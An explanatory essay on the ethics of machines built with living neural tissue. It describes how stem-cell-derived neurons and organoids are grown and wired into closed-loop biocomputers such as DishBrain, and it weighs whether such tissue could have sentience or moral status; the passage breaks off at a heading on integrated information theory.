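# The ethics of building machines with living neural tissue

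## How living neurons are built into machines

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects electrical and chemical signals from other cells and, if their combined effect is strong enough, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Electronics can record and trigger spikes, so engineers can build a machine partly out of living nerve tissue. In one kind of machine, the biocomputer, neurons grown in a laboratory do part of the information processing. In another kind, the neurons stay inside a living animal, and electronics steer the animal.

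*Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the first device built with living neurons to 2000, when researchers connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. Cultured neurons later steered a simulated animal and a simulated aircraft, and in one art project they moved ink markers across paper at exhibitions. Most of that work used animal cells, but human neurons have since become easy to make. In 2022 a team led by the Australian company Cortical Labs described DishBrain, a system that connected human or mouse neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong. Companies now sell or rent similar equipment.

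### From a skin cell to a neuron

Laboratories once had to get living human neurons from surgery, embryos or fetuses. Reprogramming lets them make neurons from other cells, such as skin cells. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, and a skin cell differs from a neuron because different genes are active in it. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that they could reset this pattern of gene activity in mouse cells, and researchers did the same with human cells a year later.

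*The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* (Thamodaran, K and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories reset a cell by forcing it to make four proteins that switch other genes on and off. Two of them, OCT4 and SOX2, start up the network of genes active in an early embryo. KLF4 helps the cell change form and stops it from destroying itself in the process. The fourth, c-MYC, speeds up the reset but also promotes cancer. In early experiments, about one in five mice grown partly from reset cells developed tumours, and some laboratories now use a substitute for c-MYC. After ten days to a month, the result is an induced pluripotent stem cell, which can multiply indefinitely and become almost any type of cell.

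Stem cells for growing neurons can be made from a small sample of a donor's skin, hair or blood. The 2013 paper *Efficient Generation of Integration-Free iPS Cells from Human Adult Peripheral Blood* describes a method that yielded 20 to 30 stem cell colonies from one millilitre of blood. A colony can start a cell line that a bank freezes, multiplies and sends to other laboratories for years, and every neuron grown from that line carries the donor's genes. Some groups still start from embryonic stem cells or fetal tissue. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, reports in *Neural organoids* that interest in fetal tissue is rising because it may copy fetal brain development more faithfully.

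Turning the stem cell into a neuron is a separate step, and the method affects the result, so "human neurons on a chip" can mean rather different mixtures of cells. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used two methods in the DishBrain paper, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. One blocks two chemical signals that would otherwise push the cells towards other tissues. It produces neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the supporting cells that keep them healthy, but it is slow, and the team saw no synchronised bursts of firing until day 73. The other method switches on a single gene, NGN2, which drives the stem cell directly towards becoming a neuron. Those cultures became active between about day 14 and day 24 and consisted largely of excitatory neurons, the type that makes its neighbours more likely to fire.

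### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

The simplest tissue is a flat neural culture. Researchers separate the cells and spread them over a surface, where they grow branches and connect into a dense web. The cells settle wherever they land, so no part of the web corresponds to a visual or motor area.

A neural organoid grows in three dimensions and organises itself. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* describes how Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University grows them. Researchers first get stem cells to form a small ball, then set it in a sticky supporting gel. If they leave the ball alone, it may develop tissue resembling several brain regions. They can instead feed it particular molecules at particular times to push it towards one region. The process takes weeks to months and does not always produce the intended tissue. Kathuria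 once tried to grow a different type of nerve cell cluster and got brainstem.

A finished organoid is about the size of a lentil and contains up to several million cells. In most current organoids, the cells resemble those of a fetal brain a few months after conception, though Undark notes that organoids older than nine months show some features that brain cells normally acquire after birth. Many researchers dislike the nickname "mini-brain". Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with scientists in the field, told Undark that organoids lack a brain's architecture as well as its size. They are like parts of a brain, in the way that a stairwell is part of a skyscraper. *Recreating the human brain*, a 2026 paper, points out that the internal arrangement of cells is not reproducible from one organoid to the next.

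An assembloid is two or more organoids joined so that their cells connect. Some authors use the word more widely; *Human Brain Organoids* also counts an organoid combined with other specialised cells. The first assembloids date from 2017, and the combinations have become more ambitious since. The Nuffield Council describes one that joined cortex to muscle, in which stimulating the cortex made the muscle twitch. Another joined four organoids to model the pathway that carries touch and pain signals from the body to the cortex.

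Most biocomputers so far use flat cultures, and some use organoids. In a third arrangement, which needs no cell culture, engineers fit electrodes to a living animal, such as an insect, and use electrical pulses to make it turn or stop. This cyborg animal has a complete nervous system, a body and drives of its own, whereas cultured tissue has only the inputs and outputs that researchers give it. Researchers can therefore infer little about what one can feel or do from evidence about the other.

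### One turn of the loop

An electrode array connects cultured neurons to a machine. It is a grid of tiny metal contacts under or around the tissue, each of which can deliver a pulse or detect the firing of nearby cells. Schottlender and colleagues list 59 electrodes for one commercial device and eight per organoid for another, so each contact covers many cells.

In a hypothetical example, a small wheeled robot has to drive down a corridor without hitting boxes. It carries a distance sensor, and a computer links the robot to a flat culture of neurons on an electrode array.

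The sensor detects a box 30 centimetres ahead, on the left. Neurons cannot use a number, so a program converts the reading into pulses by a rule the engineers chose beforehand. The pulse rate rises as the box gets nearer, from 4 a second at one metre to 40 a second at 10 centimetres, so a box at 30 centimetres produces 32 pulses a second. Because the box is on the left, the program sends the pulses to electrodes at the left edge of the grid. Kagan and colleagues used the same two kinds of code in DishBrain, combining a choice among eight electrodes with a pulse rate between 4 and 40 a second to convey where the ball was in Pong.

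Neurons near the stimulated electrodes then fire and set off others, and the activity spreads through whatever connections the culture has grown. Some neurons also fire spontaneously, so repeating the same pulses never produces quite the same response.

Software then turns the response into an action. It filters the recorded voltages, counts each sharp jump above a threshold as a spike, and adds up the spikes in two regions that the engineers have labelled "left" and "right". Suppose the rule is to steer towards the side with more spikes. If the software counts 9 on the left and 14 on the right within a tenth of a second, the robot turns right. Nothing about the cells themselves makes one region "left" and the other "right". *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper about DishBrain, likewise describes a sensory area and a motor region that the researchers had defined in advance.

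After the turn the nearest box is 60 centimetres away, and the program sends 20 pulses a second instead of 32. The loop is closed because the neurons' output has changed their next input. Most systems add a further signal to mark success or failure. When the paddle hit the ball in DishBrain, all the electrodes delivered regular pulses at 100 a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. This design was based on the free energy principle, a theory that a self-organising system changes in ways that make its input less surprising. A culture should then drift towards whatever firing avoids the misses. It would do so as connections between neurons grew stronger or weaker, so that the same 32 pulses came to produce a different count on the left and the right.

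The neurons do one step of this process. Software encodes the reading, detects and decodes the spikes, keeps the score and delivers the feedback, and people decide what counts as success. How fair it is to say that the neurons "learned" depends mostly on the decoder. If the decoding rule stays fixed and the robot hits fewer boxes by the end of the hour, the improvement must come from the cells, chance or some bias in the set-up. To rule out the last two, researchers run the same system without cells, or with cells that receive no information about the task, as Kagan and colleagues did. If the decoder is a program that learns, the cells may contribute little, because the program can improve while the tissue stays the same.

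Both kinds of system appear in the news under similar headlines. In an experiment that the Nuffield Council describes, organoids received pulses that stood for Braille letters, and accuracy reached 61% with one organoid and 83% with several combined. The organoids responded differently to different letters, but machine-learning software classified the responses. It is also unclear how much the neurons contributed to a 2026 demonstration with the shooting game Doom. Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reported that researchers had taught about 200,000 human brain cells to play the game, though not well. Buntz (2026) examined the published code in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* and found that the encoder, the decoder and the whole reward system ran on ordinary computers. The programmer, Sean Cole, had warned in the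 documentation that the decoder tended to take over choosing actions. Buntz concludes that the neurons' contribution remains unproven, but does not claim that they contributed nothing.

### Why engineers want living neurons

The most common argument for using living neurons is that they could save energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while Frontier, an American supercomputer, needs 24.6 megawatts. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, estimate that the brain is between a thousand and a million times more efficient. The range is wide because it is hard to measure what a brain does in a computer's units. A bigger problem is that the estimate is for a whole brain in a body. Schottlender and colleagues report that one commercial biocomputer draws up to about a kilowatt for some eight million neurons, while the brain runs 86 billion neurons on a fiftieth of that.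 Presumably much of the kilowatt powers the electronics and keeps the cells alive, and larger cultures might need less power per neuron, but for now the energy saving is only a hope for future machines.

A second attraction is learning from few examples. Talavera and Ulmann cite an experiment in which organoids needed 4 passes through the training data to predict a chaotic system about as well as a conventional program, which needed 50 passes to overtake them. But prediction tasks often use the tissue as a "reservoir": a signal goes in, the tissue responds in a complicated way, and software learns to read the answer from the response. The tissue may be useful there without learning much itself.

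People and animals do learn quickly, of course. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, attribute part of this to "evolutionary pre-training", the wiring that an animal is born with. A flat culture of separated cells has lost most of that wiring, so the speed at which a child learns is poor evidence about a dish. (Two of the paper's authors work for Cortical Labs, which sells biocomputers, and they are on the whole optimistic about the field.)

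Neurons store and process information in the same material, because the connections between them both hold memory and carry signals. An ordinary computer keeps its data in one place and does its calculations in another, and moving data between them takes time and energy. Individual neurons are also powerful. Patel and colleagues cite work in which imitating the input and output of one human neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. The disadvantage is that nobody can copy the contents out, so whatever a culture has learned is lost when it dies. Talavera and Ulmann use the term "mortal computing" for systems whose hardware and software cannot be separated.

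Cultures die fairly soon. Schottlender and colleagues give lifespans of up to six months for cells on one commercial device and two to twelve weeks on another. Organoids not used as processors can last much longer, and the oldest on record have been alive for five years. Size is a harder limit because organoids have no blood vessels, so food and oxygen reach the inside only by soaking in from the surrounding liquid. If an organoid grows beyond a few millimetres across, the cells in the middle starve.

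Variability may be the most awkward problem for engineers. Two organoids grown the same way from the same stem cells can differ in size, structure and mix of cells. A single culture also changes from week to week as its connections shift, so a decoder tuned to it can become inaccurate within days. Talavera and Ulmann add that there is still no general, reliable way to get information into and out of the tissue.

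Researchers are trying to overcome these limits by adding blood vessels, joining more regions together, keeping tissue alive for longer and giving it richer inputs. Some have transplanted organoids into rats and mice, where the host's blood supply feeds them. Several of these remedies would make the tissue more like a working brain. The Nuffield Council lists greater biological complexity and connection to an outside environment among the factors that could make sentience more likely. Much of what would make the tissue more useful in a machine would therefore also make it harder to treat as only a component.

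### Consciousness, sentience, valence and moral status

Consciousness means having any experience at all. Philosophers often say that a being is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that being, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a brick. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. This good or bad quality is called valence, and the pain of a burn has strongly negative valence. A creature that saw a patch of blue but had no feelings about it or anything else would be conscious without being sentient.

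Moral status differs from sentience because it concerns what others owe a being. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Smashing a parked car wrongs only its owner, but kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself. These definitions leave open whether sentience is what gives a being moral status.

Authors in this field use "sentience" to mean very different things. Kagan and colleagues used it in the title of the DishBrain paper to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A system could meet that definition without feeling anything, and other scientists objected in print that the paper's wording was unsupported and likely to mislead. The Nuffield Council uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. It notes that some philosophers use the word for any kind of experience, which is close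 to consciousness as defined above.

Talavera and Ulmann cite the DishBrain paper when they write that experiments characterise brain organoids as having a basic form of sentience. However, DishBrain used flat cultures, not organoids, and the paper claimed responsiveness, which is much less than readers of that sentence would suppose.

### Three questions

The first question is about the cell donors. Someone gives a little blood or skin for medical research, often with broad consent, which means agreeing to future studies that nobody has yet specified. Years later, neurons with that person's genes may be used to play a video game on rented hardware. Did the donor agree to that, and does it matter if they never imagined it? These questions arise even if the tissue feels nothing.

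Welfare is a separate question of whether anything in these machines can suffer, and how much. For steered animals, the uncertainty is often about how much they suffer or what the electrodes add to their ordinary lives, while for cultured tissue it is about whether the tissue can suffer at all.

The last question is about moral status, which is more complicated here than in ordinary cell culture. Neurons in a closed loop receive signals from a sensor and move a robot or a paddle, and their connections change with the results. If something in this loop ever came to matter for its own sake, it might be the tissue alone or the hybrid of tissue and electronics. The answer would affect what counts as harm, because unplugging the sensors would end the hybrid without killing any cells.

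## What would make tissue in a machine matter morally

An argument that a neural culture has moral status needs a moral premise and a factual one. The moral premise is that anything with a certain feature, such as the capacity to feel pain, matters for its own sake. The factual premise is that the culture has that feature. Philosophers can debate the moral premise without experiments, but supporting the factual one requires evidence about the tissue. People often confuse the two, so a dispute that appears to be about what a dish of neurons can feel may really be about whether the capacity to feel is what matters morally.

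The literature proposes five main features that could make tissue in a machine matter morally: sentience, consciousness of any kind, agency or higher thought, human origin, and the potential to develop. Some versions of these criteria would include almost any machine that learns, and others would exclude a newborn baby.

### Sentience

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that animals matter morally because they can suffer, whether or not they can reason or talk. *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) applies his question about suffering to biocomputers. The ethicist Julian Savulescu co-wrote the paper with Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, who declared that he holds shares in the company.

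According to the argument from sentience, if a being can feel pain or pleasure, its life can go badly or well from its own point of view. Anyone who makes its life go badly then has a reason to stop, whatever the being is made of and whoever owns it. So if a tissue culture can suffer, people owe it at least some care. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life*, a paper about synthetic organisms, adds that pain is bad for sentient beings because they mind it.

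An intelligent biocomputer therefore need not have moral status. Tamra Lysaght, a co-author of the 2023 paper, made this point in Science in Public's press release *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?* The paper cites the view that moral status depends mainly on "evaluative sophistication", the capacity for a wide range of good and bad experiences. On that view, a culture that could feel only faint discomfort would matter less than one that could also feel boredom or delight. Kagan and colleagues allow that tissue complex enough for human-like intelligence might also support richer experiences, so intelligence could be a clue to moral status without being the reason for it.

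A system can tend to avoid a signal without minding it, so the unpredictable stimulation that followed a miss in DishBrain was not necessarily a punishment. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed four conditions for suffering, which *Playing Brains* applies to DishBrain. The system must be conscious, and it must have a model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. Events must be able to put it in a bad state by frustrating its preferences, and it must be unable to step back from that state. The paper finds no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but it suggests that the system might have a rudimentary self-model, because such models seem to help organisms adapt and the culture adapts. That inference looks weak, since plenty of software adapts without a model of itself.

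Critics object that sentience is useless as a practical test because nobody knows which animals or machines have it. Some would go by behaviour instead and grant moral status to whatever interacts with people in the right ways, a view called ethical behaviourism. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Massimo Reichlin reply in *Human Brain Organoids* that this view confuses what gives a being moral status with how others find out about it. An organoid with no means of acting would fail a behavioural test even if it were in pain.

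A biocomputer could also make the opposite error likely. Its engineers choose the decoding rule, so they could make it flinch or plead without changing anything the neurons feel. Kagan and colleagues give blindsight as a human example of behaviour without experience. People with this condition have damage to the visual part of the brain and can respond to objects they report not seeing. The reply to the critics therefore seems right, but how to detect sentience in a dish remains an open question.

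### Experience that is neither good nor bad

A culture might have experiences without minding them. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a legal paper, suggests this would be the easiest kind of consciousness for an organoid to reach, if organoids can be conscious at all. It could therefore be the first kind to appear.

People who think such tissue would matter morally usually start from the premise that consciousness is valuable in itself. *Playing Brains* cites a survey by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who found general agreement that consciousness has value but serious disagreement about why. The objection to the premise is that if welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, a being that sees a patch of blue and does not care has no welfare, so nobody can harm it. According to the same paper, another philosopher, Shepherd, values consciousness because it makes pain,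 pleasure and thought possible, and these are what matter.

A defender might cite a man whose injury has left him able to see and think but unable to feel anything good or bad. Few people would say his doctors could now dispose of him. But the man still has memories, plans and a family, while a neural culture with only faint sensation has none of these. The example shows that something besides pleasure and pain can matter, but not that bare sensation does. The original argument also has a gap, because a thing can be valuable, as a painting may be, without anyone owing it anything.

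Even if tissue that was conscious but felt nothing good or bad mattered morally, a laboratory would probably have to do little about it. Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals*, suggest that researchers might need to use fewer organoids. Such tissue may also be impossible. Lavazza and Reichlin doubt that a being could have experiences that feel neither good nor bad, and if they are right, any conscious culture is also sentient.

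### Agency and thought

Other philosophers think a being matters morally if it has aims of its own, because others should not thwart those aims without good reason. Patel and colleagues list four criteria of this kind from the bioethicist J. Lomax Boyd: an evaluative stance (having preferences or values that guide action), self-directedness (roughly autonomy), agency and other-directedness. The criteria could apply to an organoid that showed evidence of subjective experience.

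A culture that moves a paddle towards a ball looks as if it has an aim. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test such appearances by looking at how a system handles its inputs. The simplest systems react by a fixed rule and remember nothing, as an ordinary thermostat does. More complex systems remember past inputs but still combine them with new ones by a fixed rule. In the most complex systems, the rule itself changes with the system's history. Kagan and colleagues think that only this last group can have agency, and that belonging to it does not guarantee agency.

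Living neurons can have a minimal kind of agency because their connections change with use. A program that adjusts itself as it learns presumably has it too. If this much agency gave moral status, a great deal of ordinary software would have moral status. Kagan and colleagues conclude that only conscious agency would be enough. (Kagan's employer benefits from a high bar for moral status, but his co-authors work at universities, and the point about software holds regardless of who makes it.) But if the agency has to be conscious, moral status seems to depend mostly on consciousness.

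Requiring more advanced thought raises a different problem. Lavazza and Reichlin point out that if moral status required the ability to make plans for one's life, most animals and some human beings would lack it. They call this "super-speciesism". Defenders of the requirement can make the weaker claim that thought affects how much a being matters or what others owe it. For example, a creature with plans for next year loses more by dying than one that lives from moment to moment. The weaker claim is plausible and fits well with the idea of evaluative sophistication.

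Kataoka and colleagues mention a more radical view from animal ethics, which holds that an animal's needs and activities deserve protection regardless of any experiences that go with them. A bird would then have a claim to fly even if it felt nothing while flying. It is hard to say what this view would mean for a neural culture, because the culture needs sugar and oxygen just as yeast does, and its only activity is a game that people chose for it.

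### Human origin and dignity

Someone might argue that all human life has dignity, that living human tissue shares in it, and that brain tissue does so most of all. *Playing Brains* takes a similar test from the Warnock Committee, which advised the British government on embryo research in the 1980s. In the paper's account, the committee protected embryos after 14 days because of their human origin, their potential to feel pain and their potential to become a human individual. DishBrain's human cultures are clearly of human origin. According to the paper, they arguably meet the pain condition too, but only on a theory of the brain in which failed predictions feel bad.

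Any argument from origin must also account for skin cells, which are human too. Laboratories grow them and throw them away, and Lavazza and Reichlin say this raises no moral concern. People treat the brain as different from other tissue, tying human distinctiveness to it, and the law uses it to decide when someone has died. But people give the brain this importance mainly because of what it does, and a culture that neither thinks nor feels lacks the activity that made brain tissue seem special.

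An example in *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology* supports this. If scientists rebuilt a mammoth by altering elephant cells, its unusual origin would not give it a different moral status from an elephant, because the capacities that matter would be the same.

Human origin can still matter in a weaker way. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* treats organoids as "human things", a special kind of object that calls for responsible stewardship. It cites the public outcry when people learned that Alder Hey and Bristol hospitals had stored human organs without consent. Nobody supposed that the organs had suffered, and the wrong was presumably to the patients and their families. The case therefore shows how people expect others to treat human tissue, but not that the tissue matters for its own sake. Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024), in *Brain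 organoids and organoid intelligence*, describe a view on which an organoid has some of the value of a subject and some of the value of an object. However, its value as a subject seems to come from either its link with the donor or its possible sentience.

Lavazza and Reichlin themselves think that arguments from dignity against biocomputers are "easily overcome". They suggest that engineers could alter the cells' DNA so that it matched no person who had ever lived. That would loosen the tie to the donor, but the neurons would still be human, and anyone who objected to using human neurons as such would still object. The comparison with skin is a better reply to the arguments from dignity.

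### Potential

A human embryo feels nothing in its first days, and people who want to protect it often appeal to what it will become. They argue that something already has a claim on others if it will grow into a person when given food and shelter. This argument doesn't apply to a neural culture, which won't grow into a person. Lavazza and Reichlin note that even an organoid, which imitates an organ, will never become a human individual.

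Defenders of embryos can distinguish between what an organism does for itself, given the right surroundings, and what technicians could make out of it. Cultured neurons have only the second kind of potential. Reprogramming gives even a skin cell the potential to become almost anything, so if that kind of potential were enough, every skin cell would matter morally.

An organoid might still have the potential to become sentient. Kataoka and colleagues consider an organoid that becomes conscious after researchers transplant it into an animal. They argue that it gains moral status only at that point, so the question is whether people may create a being whose interests they expect to override from the start. They compare this to breeding mice to develop human diseases, which research codes allow for a good enough purpose. On this view, an organoid's potential matters a great deal in deciding whether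 to keep growing it, but does not give it a present right to grow.

### Three players of the same game

The video game Pong provides a single task on which to compare these grounds. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain's human and mouse cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. Suppose a human culture, a mouse culture and a program all play equally well, and the laboratory wants to dispose of all three.

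| Proposed ground | Human neurons | Mouse neurons | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Only if they feel good or bad | Only if they feel good or bad | Only if it feels good or bad |
| Consciousness of any kind | Only if they have experiences | Only if they have experiences | Only if it has experiences |
| Minimal agency | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Conscious agency | Only if they are conscious agents | Only if they are conscious agents | Only if it is a conscious agent |
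| Human origin | Yes | No | No |
| Potential to become a person | No | No | No |

The equal scores are very little help in deciding whether the tissue matters morally. They might support a claim about agency, but the program could reach the same score in a quite different way, and blindsight shows that even a human brain can guide behaviour without reported experience. In their paper on agency, Kagan and colleagues want to use the same terms for systems that process information alike, whatever they are made of, but say that this does not make the systems morally equal.

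Someone who cares about sentience has no reason to prefer the human culture to the mouse culture unless the human culture feels more. There might be evidence that it does, but the species of the cells is not enough to show it. People also dispute whether silicon could feel anything at all, and the answer depends on one's theory of consciousness.

How researchers obtain the cells makes the disagreement more practical. Human neurons can be grown starting from a blood sample. The researchers took the mouse neurons surgically from embryos, and Kagan and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that expanding this method means killing more animals. A person who cares about suffering may therefore prefer human neurons, because making them need not hurt anything known to be sentient, while a person who cares about human origin would choose mouse neurons. No discovery about either dish would settle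 this disagreement.

Kagan and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue for biocomputers in medical research. They appeal to the "subsidiarity principle", the rule that researchers should run a test on whatever has the lowest moral status. Under this rule, if a culture could replace a monkey in a drug trial, researchers should use the culture. The argument is strong as long as the culture does have lower moral status and does replace an animal. It doesn't support using a biocomputer for a job silicon could do.

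In *Organoid Ethical Typology*, Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum (2025) would treat a human organoid that could feel in the same way as other sentient beings in a laboratory, such as research animals. Lavazza and Reichlin suggest that it might rank above a mouse or a parrot, just as people generally rank a human individual above an animal. This comparison seems doubtful, because a human individual usually has relationships and a far richer mental life, and the organoid would have neither. A mouse also has a whole body and a range of behaviour that make its suffering much easier to establish.

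### Using human neurons only as a tool

Some people would think it wrong to grow human brain cells just to run a machine, even if the tissue felt nothing and had no moral status. Lavazza and Reichlin explain this concern by comparing organoids with artificial wombs. Growing a fetus in a device might lead people to see a child as the product of a technical process, and they think this could matter even if the research never produced a baby. An organoid also goes through a process in a laboratory that normally happens in the human body. They fear that treating it as a mere instrument expresses disrespect for the human capacity for consciousness. It may also encourage a manipulative attitude towards embryos and fetuses, and weaken the values that protect "what is human".

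If using human tissue only as a tool were wrong in itself, ordinary cell culture would be wrong too, because laboratories grow skin cells solely as tools. Lavazza and Reichlin accept this practice, so on their view such use cannot be wrong in itself. The rule against treating someone as a mere means does not apply to tissue that feels and wants nothing, because the rule protects beings with ends of their own and such tissue has none.

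The objection therefore depends on a difference between neurons and skin. If the difference is only that neurons are brain cells, the objection also applies to testing a drug's toxicity on a flat culture of neurons. One could excuse the drug test because medicine is a serious purpose and Pong is not, but then the objection is to frivolous uses. If the difference is resemblance to a brain, the objection applies to organoids but hardly at all to the flat cultures inside most biocomputers. If the difference is that neural tissue might become conscious, the case for caution is much stronger, but it no longer covers tissue that feels nothing.

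Gaillard and colleagues argue that organoids raise new ethical issues because they have properties that simpler cultures lack, and that each step up in complexity adds concerns to the earlier ones. In their view, simple clumps of stem cells raise questions of quality control and storage but no special ethical issue. This is a sensible way to draw the line. It exempts ordinary cell culture from special ethical concern by judging tissue on what it can do, which again makes its use as a tool secondary.

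The remaining argument is a prediction that making neural tools will change how people treat others. Synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their genes, has had the same debate. Boldt and Müller argued that describing organisms as machines weakens the link between life and value and could eventually erode respect for higher forms of life. *Some remarks on the argument appealing to nature against synthetic biology* dismisses this criticism as unfounded. *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology* is more sympathetic. It accepts that worrying about moral status can seem superficial while the work concerns single cells, but warns that the machine metaphor could do harm once people extend it to animals and humans.

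Lavazza and Reichlin give no evidence that people who work with neural cultures come to care less about fetuses or patients, though the prediction may be true. A narrower version is more convincing. If a company's staff think of its tissue as a component, they may be slow to look for signs that it has begun to feel something. That would be a good reason to monitor how staff think of the tissue even while it feels nothing.

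Lavazza and Reichlin ultimately give most weight to the discomfort of users, who would know that part of their device had grown from someone's cells. They compare the case to laboratory-grown human meat, which nobody needs to force on a public that finds it repellent, even if philosophers may struggle to say what is wrong with eating it. They also admit that people might get used to such devices. Users' discomfort is a fair reason for companies to go slowly and to tell customers what they are using, but this reason would disappear if people stopped minding, so it cannot show that using the tissue in a machine wrongs it.

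### The tissue, the whole machine or neither

So far, "the culture" has meant whatever might matter morally. But in a biocomputer, the neurons are only one part of a loop that also includes electronics. If there is a subject, meaning someone who has experiences, it could be the tissue alone or the tissue and electronics together. For present systems, the best guess is probably that there is no subject.

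Kataoka and colleagues have examined a related case, in which a conscious human organoid is in the brain of a conscious animal. At first there would be two subjects in one skull. As the tissues connected, one subject might vanish while the other expanded, both might give way to a new one, or both might persist. The researchers suspect that once the organoid was fully integrated, it would no longer be a separate subject. They cite integrated information theory, one of the main theories of consciousness, which holds that the parts of a conscious system can contribute to its experience without having experiences themselves.

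This reasoning applies less well to machines, because the animal was conscious before the operation and a desktop computer presumably was not. So there is less reason to fear that the machine would absorb the tissue's experience, and the main question is whether the electronics add anything.

The case for the tissue alone rests on a comparison with the body. A woman who loses her sight and the use of her limbs is still the same person, so her eyes and limbs do not seem to be part of what makes her a subject. Electrodes and decoders seem to connect the tissue to the world in the same way. Kagan and colleagues, discussing agency, similarly note that a brain keeps its capacity to act even when the body cannot carry out its intentions.

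But the woman had years of experience before she was isolated, while a flat culture has only ever had input from software. *Playing Brains* argues that conscious experience is always directed at something and appears to require the possibility of sensory input. If so, the loop might be necessary for any experience. Even then, the tissue could depend on the loop for experience without the loop being part of the subject, as a person depends on air. Kataoka and colleagues also discuss "islands of awareness", streams of experience with no input or output, which would be possible only if isolated tissue could be a subject.

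The ethics of switching the machine off depend on whether the subject is the tissue, the whole system, or neither. If it is the tissue, disconnecting the game leaves the subject alive but cut off, which may or may not feel bad, while draining its food would kill it. If it is the whole system, disconnecting the game ends the subject, and it is unclear whether reconnecting it would bring back the same subject or start another. If there is no subject, neither act wrongs anyone inside the machine.

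Giving conscious tissue painkillers might not remove the moral problem. Kataoka and colleagues note that the disappearance of a conscious subject could be wrong in itself, in which case researchers would have to create fewer such subjects. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter would object to a painless disappearance only if it prevented good experiences.

Copying the software is easier to judge if the tissue is the subject. An engineer can duplicate the encoder and decoder, but the connections between the neurons stay in the dish, so the copy is neither a second subject nor a backup of the first, and deleting it harms nobody. If the whole system is the subject, running the copied program with new neurons would still produce a new individual, because their connections would be different. But if the decoder did nearly all the learning, most of what looked like a mind would be in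 the program, and the argument for treating the neurons as the subject would be much less persuasive.

Because cultures die within months, an owner might put new neurons into the same machine several times and keep its name. If the tissue is the subject, each replacement ends one life and starts another, and keeping the name hides this. Someone who thinks the whole system is the subject could say that it survives, much as a club survives a change of members. That is harder to accept if the new neurons retain nothing the old ones learned. Gradual replacement would be a more difficult case, but only if the new cells took over the existing connections one by one. Cells added at random would mostly dilute those connections.

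Living connections may join several cultures, or a program may only combine their outputs. If the tissues exchange no signals and software just averages their outputs, there seems to be no reason to think that several subjects have become one. If their cells grow into each other and begin to work as a single network, the possibilities Kataoka and colleagues describe apply again. Joining eight sentient organoids might leave one subject, which could mean that as many as eight earlier subjects had ended without a cell being killed. It might instead leave all eight, and a rule about using as few subjects as possible would then have to count them separately.

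Kataoka and colleagues think that solving this puzzle matters little ethically. They argue that if conscious organoids have roughly the status of animals, researchers could justify merging them as they now justify experiments that kill animals. That seems reasonable for research on strokes or dementia, if one accepts such experiments at all. The argument is harder to extend to a rented computer, because people usually defend animal experiments by citing scientific need, and a customer who wants a faster controller has no comparable need.

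### The facts that would matter

By these arguments, a higher score at Pong would not show that a culture matters morally. Nor would a larger number of neurons, unless size changed what the culture could experience. Kagan and colleagues note that many writers worry about three-dimensional organoids but ignore flat cultures, because they assume that the extra complexity brings new traits. Kagan and colleagues ask these writers to say at what level of complexity this happens.

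Evidence that some pattern of firing accompanies experience, or that the signal after a miss feels bad, would matter a great deal. For the hybrid, it would also matter where the learning is stored and whether the tissue stays in the same state when the loop is open. Argument can identify these as the right things to look for, but it cannot show that any of them is present in a dish.

Kagan and colleagues say that measures of consciousness developed for human patients have not been validated in cultured neurons. They expect that finding better ones will probably require developing the technology further. If they are right, researchers may have to build more complex systems before anyone can tell whether building them was a mistake.

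## What theories of consciousness say about cultured neural tissue

A theory of consciousness tries to explain what kind of physical system can have experiences. Scientists don't agree on one, so they have no accepted condition to check a neural culture against. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, cite a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories, and they see no sign that the field is converging. Nearly all the leading theories also rest on data from adults who can report what they experience, according to *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*. A condition that fits those adults may not fit a newborn, let alone tissue in a dish.

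If most theories of consciousness give the same answer about a piece of tissue, for different reasons, that answer is more credible than any one theory. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, argues that researchers can agree on which positions deserve to be taken seriously without agreeing on which is right. The positions he includes range from the view that sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to the view that a midbrain, or anything that does the same job in an insect, is enough. He excludes theories that require language and theories on which a spinal cord could feel by itself.

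Most authors who apply these theories to organoids have isolated organoids in mind, so applying the theories to tissue in a closed loop takes some extrapolation.

### Integrated information

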